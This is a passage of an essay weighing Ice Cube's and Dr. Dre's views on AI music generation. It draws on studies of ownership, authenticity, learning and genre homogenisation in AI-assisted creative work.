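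The clearest evidence for his worry comes from computer programming. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students performed better with the chatbot but retained less and felt less ownership of the work. Something similar probably happens in music, since people remember little about a problem they never had to solve. Not knowing how a song works doesn't matter to someone who needs just one for a wedding, but a person who wants to be a producer will eventually have to fix something the software got wrong.

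People also feel less attached to what they make with AI. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans and 250 Britons to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On a seven-point scale of how authentic they had felt, the Americans gave 6.14 for the solo work and 4.95 for the work with AI, and the Britons gave 6.21 and 4.97. These are fairly large effects, of 0.69 and 0.88 standard deviations. The Britons also thought their AI-assisted work contained much less of their love, but rated its quality only slightly lower.

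Most of these works were writing or visual art. The participants also chose which works to describe, and they may have used AI mainly for projects they didn't care much about. The result still complicates Cube's emphasis on labour, because the feeling that a work contained less love accounted for about three times as much of the loss of authenticity as the feeling that it had taken less effort. But love and authenticity are hard to separate in a questionnaire, so the comparison is only suggestive.

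*Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (2025) reports on practising musicians who used Rhapsody Refiner, a tool whose effectiveness depends on the user's own creativity. They usually regarded the finished song as theirs, citing the effort they had put into shaping it. One said they would "genuinely feel bad" about passing off AI work as their own. *Between the Spark and the System* reports a similar result from a larger experiment outside music, in which 400 people did a creative task and felt more ownership when the AI assisted them than when it did the task for them.

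This supports the distinction between Dre's way of working and a one-line prompt, at least in how the user feels. But Carson and colleagues cite research in which experts lost more of their sense of ownership than novices did when using AI. So the people best able to use AI well may enjoy it least, although Dre seems to be an exception, since he says he is extremely excited.

### Whether the songs sound alike

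Cube expects AI to make everything "more vanilla". Song generators do seem to pull unusual styles towards common ones. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compared generated songs in six regional genres with real examples. In five of the six, songs from the generator Mureka were closer to pop and rock than the real examples were. When Suno was asked for opera or ghazal, a South Asian form of sung poetry, its songs were closer to real pop than to the requested genre.

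Music producers who tried several AI generators for *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) worried that music would become more uniform, partly because the models handled less common styles badly. Some also changed their original ideas, occasionally beyond recognition, to fit what the software gave them. If many producers do that with the same program, their records could become more alike even if they started with different ideas.

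Researchers would still have to measure whether generators make users' songs more alike, because a generator could turn every ghazal into pop and still give each user a different pop song. They could give the same brief to two groups of producers, let only one group use a generator, and compare how much the songs vary within each group. No such experiment on music seems to exist. Medasin asked Treblo for songs in the names of two very different artists and got the same lyrics, which is weak evidence that songs do become more alike.

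Dre's habit of starting with his own beat should reduce the risk of records sounding alike, because producers who upload different music are less likely to get the same thing back. But some risk remains, since many people used the presets on drum machines even though they could program any pattern they liked.

### If the record is just as good

Blind tests could show that a beginner's AI-generated record sounds exactly as good as a trained producer's, but not whether the two records deserve equal admiration.

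Cube's best argument is that a record is partly an achievement. When people praise a guitar solo, they are praising somebody for playing it, and many would take back some of the praise if they learned that software had generated the same sound. Musicians also form opinions as they learn. Someone who has spent years programming drums has opinions about where a snare should fall, and those opinions are a large part of what listeners recognise as a style. A person who skips those years may get a good record without developing them.

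Many people feel this way about other things too. Carson and colleagues cite research in which people preferred handmade objects even when machine-made ones worked better. The complaint is also old. John Ruskin argued in 1853 that industrial manufacturing reduced the maker to a tool. Cube's attitude is therefore common and long-standing, which is some defence against the charge that he is just too old to learn new software, though it doesn't make him right.

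Effort is a poor guide to merit, which is a problem for Cube's view. Learning that a song took a year to write, or an afternoon, doesn't make it any better or worse. Sampling, which critics once dismissed as uncreative theft, is a particularly awkward example for Cube because he became famous rapping over samples. A producer who samples a funk record skips the years it takes to learn funk bass. Cube must explain why that shortcut was acceptable and prompting an AI isn't.

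He can reasonably answer that sampling turned out to be a craft, and that people got better at it with practice. But then his objection to prompting depends on whether people can get better at that too. *MusicScaffold*, a study of adolescents, suggests that there is something to learn. It may not be enough to fill a career, especially if the software keeps improving and needs less from its users.

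Dre's best argument is that most people encounter a record only as sound. They don't know how many takes the singer needed or who played the bass, and few ask. Knowing how a record was made can also mislead them, as it misled the listeners who described differences between identical piano performances. Similarly, many critics of sampling failed to hear how good the records were because they disapproved of the method. A listener gains nothing by refusing to enjoy a beautiful record because an untrained teenager made it.

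But a song can also be something one person tells another. A verse about prison means more from a rapper who has served time than from software. The people in Wu and Holmes's study who imagined fewer stories were not obviously mistaken, since they had reason to think nobody had meant anything by the music.

Dre doesn't consistently hold that only the record matters, either. When he told Cube that he would respect a producer who used AI to copy him, he was speaking "as a creative force and as an innovator". Those words describe a person and what he has done, and anyone who respects innovators has to care how records are made, at least when judging the people who made them.

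Judging the record and its maker separately would remove much of the conflict. Someone can love a generated song and still think that the person who typed the prompt deserves little credit. Dre and Cube could probably both accept that, but they would still disagree about a listener who loves a song and then finds out that nobody played, sang or wrote it. Cube would say that she has learned something about the song, while Dre would tell her to listen again and judge it by how it sounds.
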